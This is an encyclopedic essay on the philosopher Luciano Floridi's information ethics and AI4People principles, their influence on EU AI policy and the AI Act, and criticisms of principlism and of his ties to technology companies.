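# Luciano Floridi's influence on AI ethics and the criticisms of his approach

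## Floridi's ideas, his Oxford laboratory and his co-authors

Luciano Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, is an Italian and British philosopher who works on the ethics of information, computing and artificial intelligence (AI). He spent most of his career at Oxford, where he founded the Digital Ethics Lab, and since 2023 he has directed the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. In 2018 he and a group of co-authors proposed five principles for AI, and he sat on the European Commission's expert group that wrote the EU's AI ethics guidelines in 2019. His critics object that such principles change little, that he has been too close to the technology companies he advises, and that he is wrong to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

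Floridi began with fairly conventional work in logic and the theory of knowledge, not with computers. The Oxford Internet Institute's staff profile, *Professor Luciano Floridi*, lists a doctorate at Warwick in 1990, research with the philosopher Michael Dummett at Oxford, and books on scepticism. In the late 1990s he turned to what he calls the philosophy of information, which asks what information is, how people make knowledge out of data, and what they owe to a world they have come to see in terms of information. He was a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for the study of the internet, from 2013 until he left for Yale in July 2023.

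Floridi's other posts extended his influence beyond his professorship. He has been editor-in-chief of *Philosophy & Technology* since 2010, which gives him a say in what a young field publishes. Until 2020 he also chaired the Data Ethics Group of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. According to his Oxford profile, he has also advised the House of Lords, the Cabinet Office, the UK's data protection regulator and the European Commission.

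### Infosphere and onlife

Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, defined the infosphere as the environment made up of "the totality of information entities", including all agents, together with processes, their properties and their relations to one another. In that article, an information entity is any consistent packet of information, which includes anything logically possible, such as a novel, a dog, a stone or a person not yet born. The infosphere is therefore broader than the internet. When somebody pays for groceries by phone, it includes the shopper, the phone, the bank's fraud-detection software, the record of the payment and the tin of tomatoes.

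The futurist Alvin Toffler wrote of an "info-sphere" in *The Third Wave* in 1980, so Floridi did not coin the word "infosphere", although the University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a 2021 submission to Britain's national assessment of research, credits him with it. Floridi added the metaphysics. When a commentator treated the infosphere as a space shaped by economic forces, Floridi (2009) answered in *Understanding Information Ethics* that the word was another way of speaking of Being. It is easy to slip back into the narrower sense of the digital environment alone, as the 1999 article does in a passage on hackers for whom the infosphere feels like a dream or a game.

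Floridi describes four revolutions in how humans understand themselves. Copernicus moved them from the centre of the universe, Darwin put them back among the animals, and Freud argued that their minds are not transparent to themselves. In the "fourth revolution", which Floridi associates with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, humans come to see themselves as informational organisms ("inforgs") among many others, some of them engineered.

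Floridi's more modest idea of "onlife" describes a life in which people can no longer tell being online from being offline. A woman walks to work while her watch counts her steps, her phone reports her position to a map, and the map sends her round a closed street. The question of when she went online has no useful answer. Floridi brought the word into European policy as chair of the Commission's Onlife Initiative, a project on public space in the digital transition that produced *The Onlife Manifesto*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the Commission then based a call for research proposals on the project, under the heading of a "human-centric digital age". In this early example of Floridi's influence, his group's thinking fed into what the Commission would pay other researchers to study.

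### Does everything have some value?

Floridi's concept of the infosphere comes with a moral theory, which he calls information ethics. He wanted philosophers to take computer ethics seriously, and complained that they treated it like the ethics of carpentry. His argument concerns who or what counts morally. Virtue ethics focuses on the person who acts, while Kantian and consequentialist theories focus on the action. Medical and environmental ethics focus on whoever or whatever the action affects, and have steadily widened that group to include patients who cannot speak for themselves, animals and, for some ecologists, whole landscapes. Floridi saw no good place to stop this widening, and argued that every entity, simply because it exists and is information, has an "initial, overridable, equal right to exist" and to develop according to its nature.

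Floridi derived four laws from this. Agents ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, and they ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote the infosphere's welfare by adding to the quantity, quality and variety of information. Entropy here means the loss of form, pattern or content, as when a manuscript burns, rather than the quantity used in physics.

Floridi's most vivid example is a boy alone in a dumping-ground, smashing the windscreens of abandoned cars that nobody will ever want. Most people feel that he is doing something slightly wrong. A utilitarian has trouble explaining why, since the boy enjoys himself and nobody suffers. A Kantian also struggles, because the boy would happily let everyone else join in. A virtue ethicist can object that the game may harm the boy's character, but Floridi replies that we expect this harm only because we already disapprove of the game. His own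 explanation is that the boy is destroying things pointlessly and showing them no respect. The example has some force, but it relies heavily on one faint intuition, and it seems at least as natural to think that the game reveals something unattractive about the boy as to think that he has wronged the things he smashes.

Deleting a database is a better test, since people do it every day. Floridi took up the case in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, where he wrote that calling the destruction of an old copy a moral crime would be "just too silly". But suppose the database is unique, and two worlds are identical except that someone has destroyed it in one of them. On his view, the world that still has the database is very slightly better, because there is more in it.

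A computer virus is a harder case because the object being deleted does damage. Floridi separates objects from "messages", his term for the processes by which one object acts on another. No object can have negative value, and only a logical contradiction has no value at all. A message, though, can be bad if it degrades whatever it reaches. This gives a tolerable, if odd, result for a virus in a hospital's records. The code keeps a little value, but the spread of the infection is an evil, and the administrator who deletes the code sacrifices that little value to protect the far more valuable records.

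Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, argued in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008) that Floridi's laws against entropy conflict with deleting viruses and spam. He put the spam alone at over 40 billion messages a day in 2007. He anticipated the reply that spam emails are messages rather than objects, and answered that the line between the two is not clear and that a spam email is well formed, has a meaning, and is true at least for its sender. His disagreement with Floridi rests on his view that things have no value by themselves and acquire it through people's dealings with them and with one another. He also argued that communication and memory work by selection, so an infosphere in which nobody ought to lose anything is a "Platonic fantasy".

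In *There's something about Mary* (2004), Kenneth Himma had raised a different objection to the theory by asking what kind of thing an information object could be. Floridi's example was a chess pawn. Players can replace a lost pawn with a cork and carry on, so he said the real pawn is a bundle of data and rules. Himma answered that the pawn would then be a set of propositions, which is abstract in the way numbers are, so nobody could destroy it. Wiping the database would clear marks from a disk but leave the abstract object unchanged, which would make the four laws impossible to break.

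This argument works only if the information object is something over and above the ordinary thing. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, a set of replies to critics, suggests that it is not. To call a person an informational organism is to describe the person at a particular "level of abstraction", much as a biologist may describe the same person as a two-legged primate. On this reading the object can burn, but it is harder to see why a change of description should reveal any value. Himma also offered a simpler alternative, which is that people find information useful, as they find property useful, and that this is enough to ground duties to those people to preserve it.

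Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, was the friendliest of these critics. In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), he agreed that ethics should not stop at human beings and that some inanimate things deserve respect, but he found no good argument that everything does. People respect a flag for what it stands for and a neighbour's hammer for the neighbour's sake, and neither object needs intrinsic value for that. He added that if things have worth simply as information, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and Shakespeare no more than pulp fiction.

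The complaint about toxic waste is partly unfair. Floridi had already written in 1999 that entities differ in dignity, and had ranked responsible agents highest because only they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. Brey is more convincing about the missing argument. In his published reply, Floridi said that Brey had the reasoning backwards. Floridi's view was that things deserve respect because they have value, and he said he had never inferred the value from the respect. He added that the value of non-sentient things is minimal and "easily overridable". He then asked his critics to name anything that is intrinsically worthless, and proposed that we treat each thing as valuable until it is "proven guilty". This only shifts the burden of proof, and a critic who sees no value in a speck of dust can equally ask Floridi to prove that it has some.

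Floridi also didn't think ordinary opinion could settle the matter, since it once denied full worth to slaves and women. That is a fair point against Himma in particular, who judged the theory by common moral intuitions. But Floridi's example of the boy in the dumping-ground also appeals to common intuition.

Calling the value of information objects "overridable" restores common sense about the virus, but it fits poorly with the 1999 article, in which an increase in entropy may often be inevitable but "is never morally justified". Another problem is that if the interests of patients, owners and users outweigh the object's value in nearly every real case, the decision rests on those interests. Floridi saw this objection and denied that some weightier concern is always present, though he accepted that information ethics would prove its worth only through its applications. His later work on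 AI does little to answer the objection. The five principles of 2018 take four ideas from medical ethics and add explicability (people should be able to understand an AI system, and somebody should answer for it). None of them depends on a duty to databases, and a reader can accept all five while rejecting the value of information objects.

### The Digital Ethics Lab

Floridi had already run a group at Oxford, the Information Ethics Group, which he set up with his colleague Jeff Sanders in 2001. The Digital Ethics Lab, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2017) launched on 17 May 2017, was more practical. Its more than twenty topics included algorithms, data governance, cyberconflict, e-health, robotics and surveillance. In 1999 Floridi had warned that information ethics would not be immediately useful for solving particular problems, but the lab offered outside parties from every sector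 "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options". Google, Facebook and Microsoft helped fund his research in this period.

The work was called digital ethics, which Floridi divides into the ethics of data (how people collect, process and share it), of algorithms (including AI and robots) and of practices (such as programming, hacking and professional codes). This division suited governments and firms better than his metaphysics did, probably because it sorts problems roughly as an organisation would meet them.

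Mariarosaria Taddeo, a colleague at Oxford, was one of his best-known collaborators. After a doctorate at Padua and research fellowships at Warwick and Hertfordshire, she worked at Oxford on the ethics of cyber conflict and on principles for the use of AI in national defence. The British defence ministry's science laboratory funded the work on AI principles. She and Floridi wrote "How AI can be a force for good" for *Science* in 2018. She is still at the Oxford Internet Institute, now as Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies, and has edited the journal *Minds and Machines* since 2016.

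Josh Cowls, Jessica Morley and Jakob Mökander published with Floridi as doctoral students at the institute. Cowls co-wrote the paper on the five principles. Morley worked on health technology and on how developers might turn principles into practice. Mökander worked on ethics-based auditing, a structured check of whether an organisation's AI systems and conduct agree with its stated principles. Morley later joined Floridi's centre at Yale, and Mökander went to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London.

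Floridi stopped directing the Oxford laboratory in June 2021, two years before he gave up his Oxford chair. He is the founding director of the Yale centre, which continues the same line of work under nearly the same name.

### Citations, prizes and other measures

Floridi was the most cited living philosopher in the world in 2020, according to one ranking based on Scopus, a large database of academic publications. This is remarkable because his subject had little standing among philosophers when he took it up. The ranking shows that a great many researchers have cited his papers, but it is much less informative about why they did so or whose ideas they were citing.

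The 2018 paper on the five principles has thirteen authors. A count that gives each author full credit adds every citation of it to thirteen totals, and a philosopher who usually writes alone cannot accumulate citations at that rate. Papers on AI also draw citations from medicine, law and computer science, where researchers publish far more than philosophers do. Members of a research group also cite one another, and a raw total does not separate those citations from citations by outsiders. Taddeo, who belongs to the same circle, was editor of *Minds and Machines* when it published the five principles. None of this suggests anything improper, and small fields often look like this, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as the judgment of philosophers in general.

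Floridi's citation count includes papers that argue he was wrong, such as those by Himma, Brey and Capurro. Attracting such criticism is still a kind of influence, and there is good evidence of it. In 2008, the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* gave a special issue to his work, and the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on computing printed two rounds of comment on it. Capurro reported that the 1999 article was among the first ten of some 436,000 Google results for "information ethics", but noted that this measured public attention, not academic impact. *An Illustrated Introduction to the Infosphere* (Van der Veer Martens, 2015) surveyed the reception of Floridi's ideas in library and information studies.

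Most of Floridi's prizes came early and from specialists. The American Philosophical Association gave him its Barwise Prize in 2009, and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology gave him its Weizenbaum Award in 2013, both before governments were asking about AI ethics. Italy made him a Knight of the Grand Cross, its highest honour, in 2022. These honours are good evidence of esteem, but they don't show whether anyone built a system or wrote a rule differently because of him.

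Oxford's submission to the national research assessment does try to show that, but Oxford had an interest in the result, which helps to decide how much public money a university receives. The submission rests partly on letters from people who had worked with Floridi. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, wrote that Floridi's work had "had a major impact on the wider government, business, and academic community". Such letters show that influential people valued his advice, but not what they would have done without it. The submission also includes a smaller but more concrete example. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and AI, took its definition of "data ethics" from Floridi, who sat on its board.

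## The five principles for AI and the case against relying on principles

Policymakers know Floridi best for a list of five principles for AI. The list came out of AI4People, a forum on the social impact of AI that the European institute Atomium launched in February 2018. Floridi chaired the forum's scientific committee. Companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing ethical principles so quickly that an organisation could choose whichever set suited it. In the paper *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) therefore tried to condense the existing lists rather than add a competing one.

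### From 47 principles to five

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, explained how they chose their material. They wanted documents that were under three years old, dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations of at least national scope. They settled on six:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised
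- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics
- the House of Lords committee's report on AI
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups

They then trimmed the lists. Asilomar has 23 principles, and they left out five that concern the conduct of research. The Partnership has eight tenets, and they counted only three. This left 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar.

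Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 principles with four from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made these four famous in a textbook for doctors and researchers. Their method, principlism, guides decisions by a short list of general principles instead of one moral theory, so a Kantian and a utilitarian on the same hospital committee can both use it. Most of the 47 fitted under the four, but all six documents also called for people to be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. None of the four covered this, so Floridi and his co-authors added a fifth principle, explicability.

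Beneficence means that AI should promote well-being, preserve human dignity and help sustain the planet. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, including invasions of privacy, misuse and an AI arms race, and being cautious about how capable AI systems may become. Autonomy means that people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over to AI and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice covers discrimination, the sharing of benefits, and the protection of arrangements such as social insurance.

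Explicability covers two questions, "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" Someone whose bank uses software to refuse them a loan needs an answer to both. Floridi and Cowls argued that the other four principles depend on explicability, because people must understand something of what a system does to tell whether it does good or whom to blame for an injustice.

Floridi and Cowls explain how they selected the documents, but they give no procedure for sorting 47 principles under five headings. This matters because other reviewers found other headings. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents in 2019, and Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, reported the themes that appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. That list does not include beneficence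 or autonomy. The documents overlap considerably, but using the headings from medical ethics was partly a choice. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledged that their sample came from Western democracies or global initiatives and would benefit from other perspectives.

AI4People set out five principles and 20 recommendations, including an EU oversight agency modelled on the European Medicines Agency, compulsory insurance for some kinds of AI, an ombudsperson to look into unfair uses, and procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court. Floridi and his colleagues also wanted public money for AI that benefits society and zones with lighter regulation for testing it. Critics who treat the principles as the whole proposal overlook the recommendations, though the principles did spread much more widely.

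### The path into European law

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which included Floridi and several of his AI4People co-authors, released draft guidelines in December 2018, less than a month after the AI4People paper came out. The draft used the same five headings. In the final version of April 2019, the group dropped beneficence and kept the other four principles, two of them under plainer names. It then turned the four principles into seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) lists in full. The table roughly matches each of Floridi's principles with its closest counterparts in the guidelines and in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

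| Floridi's principle | Expert group's principle | Nearest of the seven requirements | Nearest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | None | Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance | Risk management, robustness, cybersecurity, data governance |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
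| Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data |
| Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; accountability | Instructions for use, documentation, record-keeping |

Floridi and Cowls wrote that the expert group had "largely adopted" their framework, and that the group's guidelines had in turn influenced the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Forty-two governments endorsed those principles in May 2019. The claim about the expert group is convincing because the group's draft has the same headings as the framework, and "explicability" is an unusual word for two groups to choose independently. The OECD's principles cover similar ground, but they use "transparency and explainability" and treat accountability separately. Dozens of lists contained those ideas by then, so it is harder to tell how much Floridi influenced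 the OECD.

In a September 2026 interview, ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, he went further and said that the expert group's guidelines "became the ethical frame of the AI Act". But EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that the Commission used only five of the seven requirements when it proposed the Act in April 2021. In a footnote, the Commission explained that it left out environmental and social well-being because it was "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". EUobserver seems to count this as two requirements, but the guidelines treat it as one, so the footnote explains only one omission and the figure of five may be slightly too low.

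The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act included an article of general principles for all AI systems. Oeko-Institut welcomed the amendments' attention to "social and environmental well-being" in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*. The negotiators removed the article and moved the principles to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists all seven requirements from the guidelines as "non-binding ethical principles". Under *Recital 7* (European Commission), the rules for high-risk systems should also take the guidelines into account.

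Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no obligations of their own. Floridi's statement is therefore fair if "frame" means the thinking behind the Act, and several of the requirements do closely resemble its binding duties. It is too generous if it suggests that the Act makes companies follow the guidelines. Mantelero (2025) criticises the Act for relying mainly on levels of risk rather than on principles designed for AI. The recital includes the expert group's requirements but not its four principles, so the word "explicability" was lost.

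### Why medicine may be a poor model

Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on such lists. He worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and had written an influential 2016 paper on the ethics of algorithms with Floridi and Taddeo. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he accepted that AI ethics had converged on something like the four medical principles, but argued that principlism works in medicine because of institutions around it that AI development lacks.

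One of these is a shared aim. Doctors may disagree about what health is, but they and their patients both want the patient to be well, and the law gives doctors fiduciary duties to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company may sell a system to a bank, which uses it on loan applicants, and the three parties can want quite different things. The developer's managers also answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt granted that hospitals face commercial pressure too, but thought the pressure on AI developers was much greater.

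Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors and lawmakers revised the rules of research after scandals such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Over time this produced a detailed understanding of what makes a good doctor. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable understanding of what makes a good developer, so they have to rely on words like "fairness" and "dignity", which people can agree on while disagreeing about what they require.

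In hospitals, principles rarely settle a case directly. Ethics committees, precedents and local policies turn them into guidance that doctors can use. Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent in commercial AI development. He added that people who agree on a principle may not agree on the rules derived from it, so they have to justify each step from principle to rule separately.

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, while a software developer needs no licence and loses little by being expelled from a professional association. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cited a meta-analysis that found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

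Mittelstadt's argument gives a persuasive reason to expect less from principles in AI than in medicine. It doesn't show that they do nothing, and he didn't claim that it did. He proposed licences for developers of high-risk AI, independent ethical audits, and more attention to companies and their business models instead of individual engineers. He also said a principled approach would count as a success if it led to regulation that created clear duties to users.

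With the AI Act, the EU chose binding rules where most regulators had issued guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The argument about accountability has therefore weakened in Europe since 2019. The argument about shared aims has not, because the Act does not make AI development a profession or require companies to put the people their systems affect before their shareholders.

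### When principles conflict

Another weakness is that the list doesn't rank the principles. Suppose a hospital wants a model to pick out emergency patients who will need intensive care within a day. Of the next 1,000 arrivals, 100 will need it, and 20 of those belong to a minority whose medical records are incomplete. Model A finds 72 of the 80 majority patients and 12 of the 20 minority patients. Model B finds 64 and 16. Both raise the same number of false alarms.

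Beneficence favours Model A, which finds 84 patients, while Model B finds 80. Justice seems to favour Model B, which finds 80% of each group, while Model A finds 90% of one and 60% of the other. If Model B is also a simple points score that a nurse can check by hand, explicability favours it too. But choosing Model B means missing four more patients who are about to become critically ill. All five principles are relevant, but they don't specify how many missed patients equal treatment is worth. Neither does the AI Act, although it classes emergency triage systems as high-risk.

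A defender can reply that Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their principles either, and expected doctors to balance them case by case. That's true, and a fixed ranking would probably give absurd results somewhere. But this raises Mittelstadt's argument again, because balancing works best with committees, precedents and people with a duty to the patient. A hospital has these, but the company that trained the model may not.

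Luke Munn rejected the whole approach in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He called the principles meaningless because people disagree about what they require, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He thought they were worse than useless because they draw money and talent away from better work. Elizabeth Seger replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for technical rules, but argued that they are mainly valuable for shaping the culture in which people build AI.

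Seger's defence is more modest and more plausible than the usual case for principles. But it is a claim about what changes people's behaviour, so it needs evidence. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited offers only partial support, because both culture and enforcement mattered in those studies.

### Does explicability belong on the list?

Scott Robbins objected to explicability, the one principle that Floridi and his co-authors had added. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A rejected loan applicant deserves reasons whether the decision came from a neural network or a bank manager, but nobody needs reasons from software that sorts holiday photographs. Requiring all AI to be explicable would therefore rule out harmless uses for no benefit.

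Robbins's "catch" is that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. If they do, he said, they could program those considerations directly and would not need machine learning.

Robbins is right that the stakes of a decision should determine how much explanation people can demand, but the catch he describes proves less than he wanted. A doctor may know that a patient's postcode is a bad reason for sending them home without knowing how to weigh forty blood measurements. An explanation showing that a program used the postcode is then useful, even though the doctor could not have written the program. In 2022, Christian Herzog defended explicability in medicine, arguing that explicable systems help doctors and patients talk to each other and help researchers learn from practice.

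Some of Floridi's own circle have conceded part of the criticism. Morley and colleagues wrote that explicability is a "second order principle" that helps people to meet the other four, rather than a moral principle like them. They also described how explanations can mislead. A lender that turned down a mortgage because of the applicant's sex could truthfully say that a much higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning the real reason. In a case like this, the accountability half of explicability helps the applicant more than the intelligibility half, and it may have been a mistake to put both under one word.

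### Tools and audits

Floridi accepted that organisations can abuse principles. He coined "ethics bluewashing" for misleading claims about how ethical a digital product is, and "ethics shopping" for choosing principles to justify what one already does. His group replied to the critics mainly by working on the missing step between a principle and a working system.

In *From What to How*, Morley and colleagues looked for tools that developers could already use. They checked more than 1,000 search results and reviewed 425 sources. They then placed each tool where it might help on a grid of the five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch.

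The tools were very unevenly spread. Explicability at the testing stage had the most tools, mainly statistical methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for early planning. Few tools helped anyone assess a system's effects on individuals once it was in use, and fewer still covered its effects on society as a whole. Most tools came with little guidance on how to apply them, and even those with free code often had thin documentation and required a lot of skill. The paper suggested that explicability attracted so much work partly because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve.

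This research is useful, but it mostly confirms Mittelstadt's point about method rather than answering it. Morley and colleagues also conceded that nobody knew what effect the tools would have in practice, and that the first company to take ethics fully seriously might put itself at a disadvantage.

Ethics-based auditing, which checks systems and conduct against stated principles, is the more ambitious answer. Under the proposal by Mökander, Morley and colleagues in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), auditors could examine a person or a department as well as software. An auditor independent of the normal chain of command would examine why the system makes its decisions, read the code and measure the effects. Mökander and colleagues want audits to be continuous and to feed back into the design, and unethical behaviour to have consequences.

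At the imaginary hospital, an audit of Model A should reveal the gap between 90% and 60% and record who decided to accept it, but it would not show whether accepting it was right. Mökander and colleagues say that audits cannot settle conflicts between values. They also let an organisation choose the principles for its own audit, provided they are coherent and justifiable, which leaves room for the ethics shopping that Floridi complained about. Companies can also withhold information or cheat, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests. For these reasons, Mökander and colleagues want regulators to authorise the auditors and keep the final power to impose sanctions.

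The best-known trial took place at the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit, and published the results as *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). The main difficulties were ordinary management problems, such as applying one standard across a decentralised company, deciding which systems to audit, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring results. Mökander and Floridi disclosed in the paper that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

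The study shows that a large company can carry out such an audit, and its account of the obstacles is believable because it is not especially flattering. It is much weaker evidence that audits improve AI systems, because it covers only one company, which had volunteered, and includes no similar company for comparison. One of its findings was also that outcomes are difficult to measure.

More recent research has not filled this gap. In 2025, Papademas and colleagues still described a "chasm" between frameworks and practical methods. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues wrote that there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how people design AI, but their main sources for this claim are from 2019 and 2020. They also cite newer surveys in which developers understand at least some of the ethical issues and report pressure to put performance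 first.

In their own experiment, the researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that honoured different principles. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular overall. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers concluded that these people would rather leave the matter to regulators.

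## Ties to technology companies and the question of independence

AstraZeneca funded a doctoral student who studied the company's own audit, a modest example of a common arrangement. While Floridi was advising governments on AI, technology companies also funded some of his research and invited him to advise them. His critics have drawn different conclusions from this, some much better supported than others.

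### Google's two advisory councils

In May 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove links to information about them that was "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". This left Google to decide which requests to grant, and in July it set up an advisory council on the "right to be forgotten". According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council on the Right to be Forgotten* (2014), the council had ten members. They included Floridi, Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, and two Google executives, chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond. The council held public meetings around Europe that autumn and finished its work in 2015.

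*Google's Philosopher*, a profile in Pacific Standard, described Floridi pressing the other speakers hard at these meetings. He thought Google should ask whether a piece of information helps to make a person who they are, and compared this with the rule that people may sell their hair but not their liver. Where somebody had lunch yesterday is more like hair. The test is less helpful in the case that led to the ruling, which concerned an old notice about the auction of a Spanish lawyer's repossessed home. It's unclear whether a money problem he had cleared up years earlier is part of who he is.

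Google announced its second council on 26 March 2019, to advise on AI and other advanced technologies. Google (2019) listed eight members, including Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) reported that the council would meet four times that year and that its topics would include facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition against James over her views on transgender people and immigration. The economist Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council, and Google dissolved it on 4 April.

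Floridi had publicly sided with the campaign against James. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a statement in which he called asking for her advice "a grave error" and said that he had personally recommended her removal. But he did not resign. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reported that he had not known who the other members would be and doubted whether "resigning before even trying is the best course of action".

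This quick, public criticism of a company that funded him suggests he was not a compliant adviser. The harder question is whether he should have accepted the seat. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said that ethics boards need real authority and public accountability to have a meaningful effect. Other experts in the article wanted a board that could refuse projects, a power Google had not offered its council, and doubted that four meetings a year could change much.

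### Who paid for the research

Floridi's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists his funders over five years. They include Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, as well as the European Commission, a British research council, the Alan Turing Institute and an Oxford University fund. The profile also lists unpaid advisory posts, including places on Facebook's working group on digital ethics and on advisory boards at the accountancy firm EY and the Vodafone Institute.

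Journalists have reported much the same. In the *New Statesman* article *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes*, Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021) named Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Tencent and Fujitsu as Floridi's funders. EUobserver reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab, and that Floridi had declared direct funding from Google and Facebook on a paper about AI principles, which he published while advising the EU on the same subject.

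None of these accounts gives the size of Floridi's grants. The most widely circulated figure is for the whole university. *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019), an earlier *New Statesman* investigation, used freedom of information requests to show that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years. Much of that paid for technical research, so it is a poor guide to what Floridi's group received.

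### The expert group and its "red lines"

Company money matters more when the person receiving it is helping to write public policy, as Floridi was on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group. EUobserver counted 26 business representatives among the group's 56 members, along with 21 academics, six people from civil society and three from public agencies. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, said the final group had 50 members, 23 of them from industry (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022). EUobserver's higher total probably includes both members who left and their replacements.

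The best-known dispute in the group was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to draft them. After holding workshops, they proposed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the document. Metzinger later told EUobserver that the industry representatives had threatened to leave over it, and that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, had told him to take out any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. The final guidelines called these uses "critical concerns".

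These accounts rely heavily on Metzinger, who lost the argument, but other members supported parts of them. Ursula Pachl, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope had made sure the term was removed. None of the accounts attributes the removal to Floridi. Klöver and Fanta name him in connection with a separate passage, on the long-term risks of very advanced AI. He and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum reportedly threatened to withdraw over it. It would therefore be wrong to cite the removal of the red lines as an example of what Google got for its money. Some of the red lines also returned in the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition.

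Business representatives didn't get everything they wanted either. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the EU's text, the group refused.

### Dictating findings and choosing scholars

There is little evidence in Floridi's case for the simplest accusation against industry funding, which is that companies tell scholars what to conclude. Neither EUobserver nor Clarke and colleagues reported a company changing anything he wrote, and researchers at institutes with similar funding told Clarke and colleagues that they felt no outward pressure to be less critical. Floridi said in 2022 that he did all his work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Some of his opinions are also unlikely to suit a company that sells advertising. For example, he holds that personal information is part of the person, so taking it is closer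 to kidnapping than to theft.

Critics also accuse companies of choosing scholars who already agree with them. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that money need not change anybody's views, because academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for its money. An anonymous academic told Clarke and colleagues that companies look for uncritical researchers, preferably with political connections, and then support them. This person said companies want to amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with" rather than silence all criticism.

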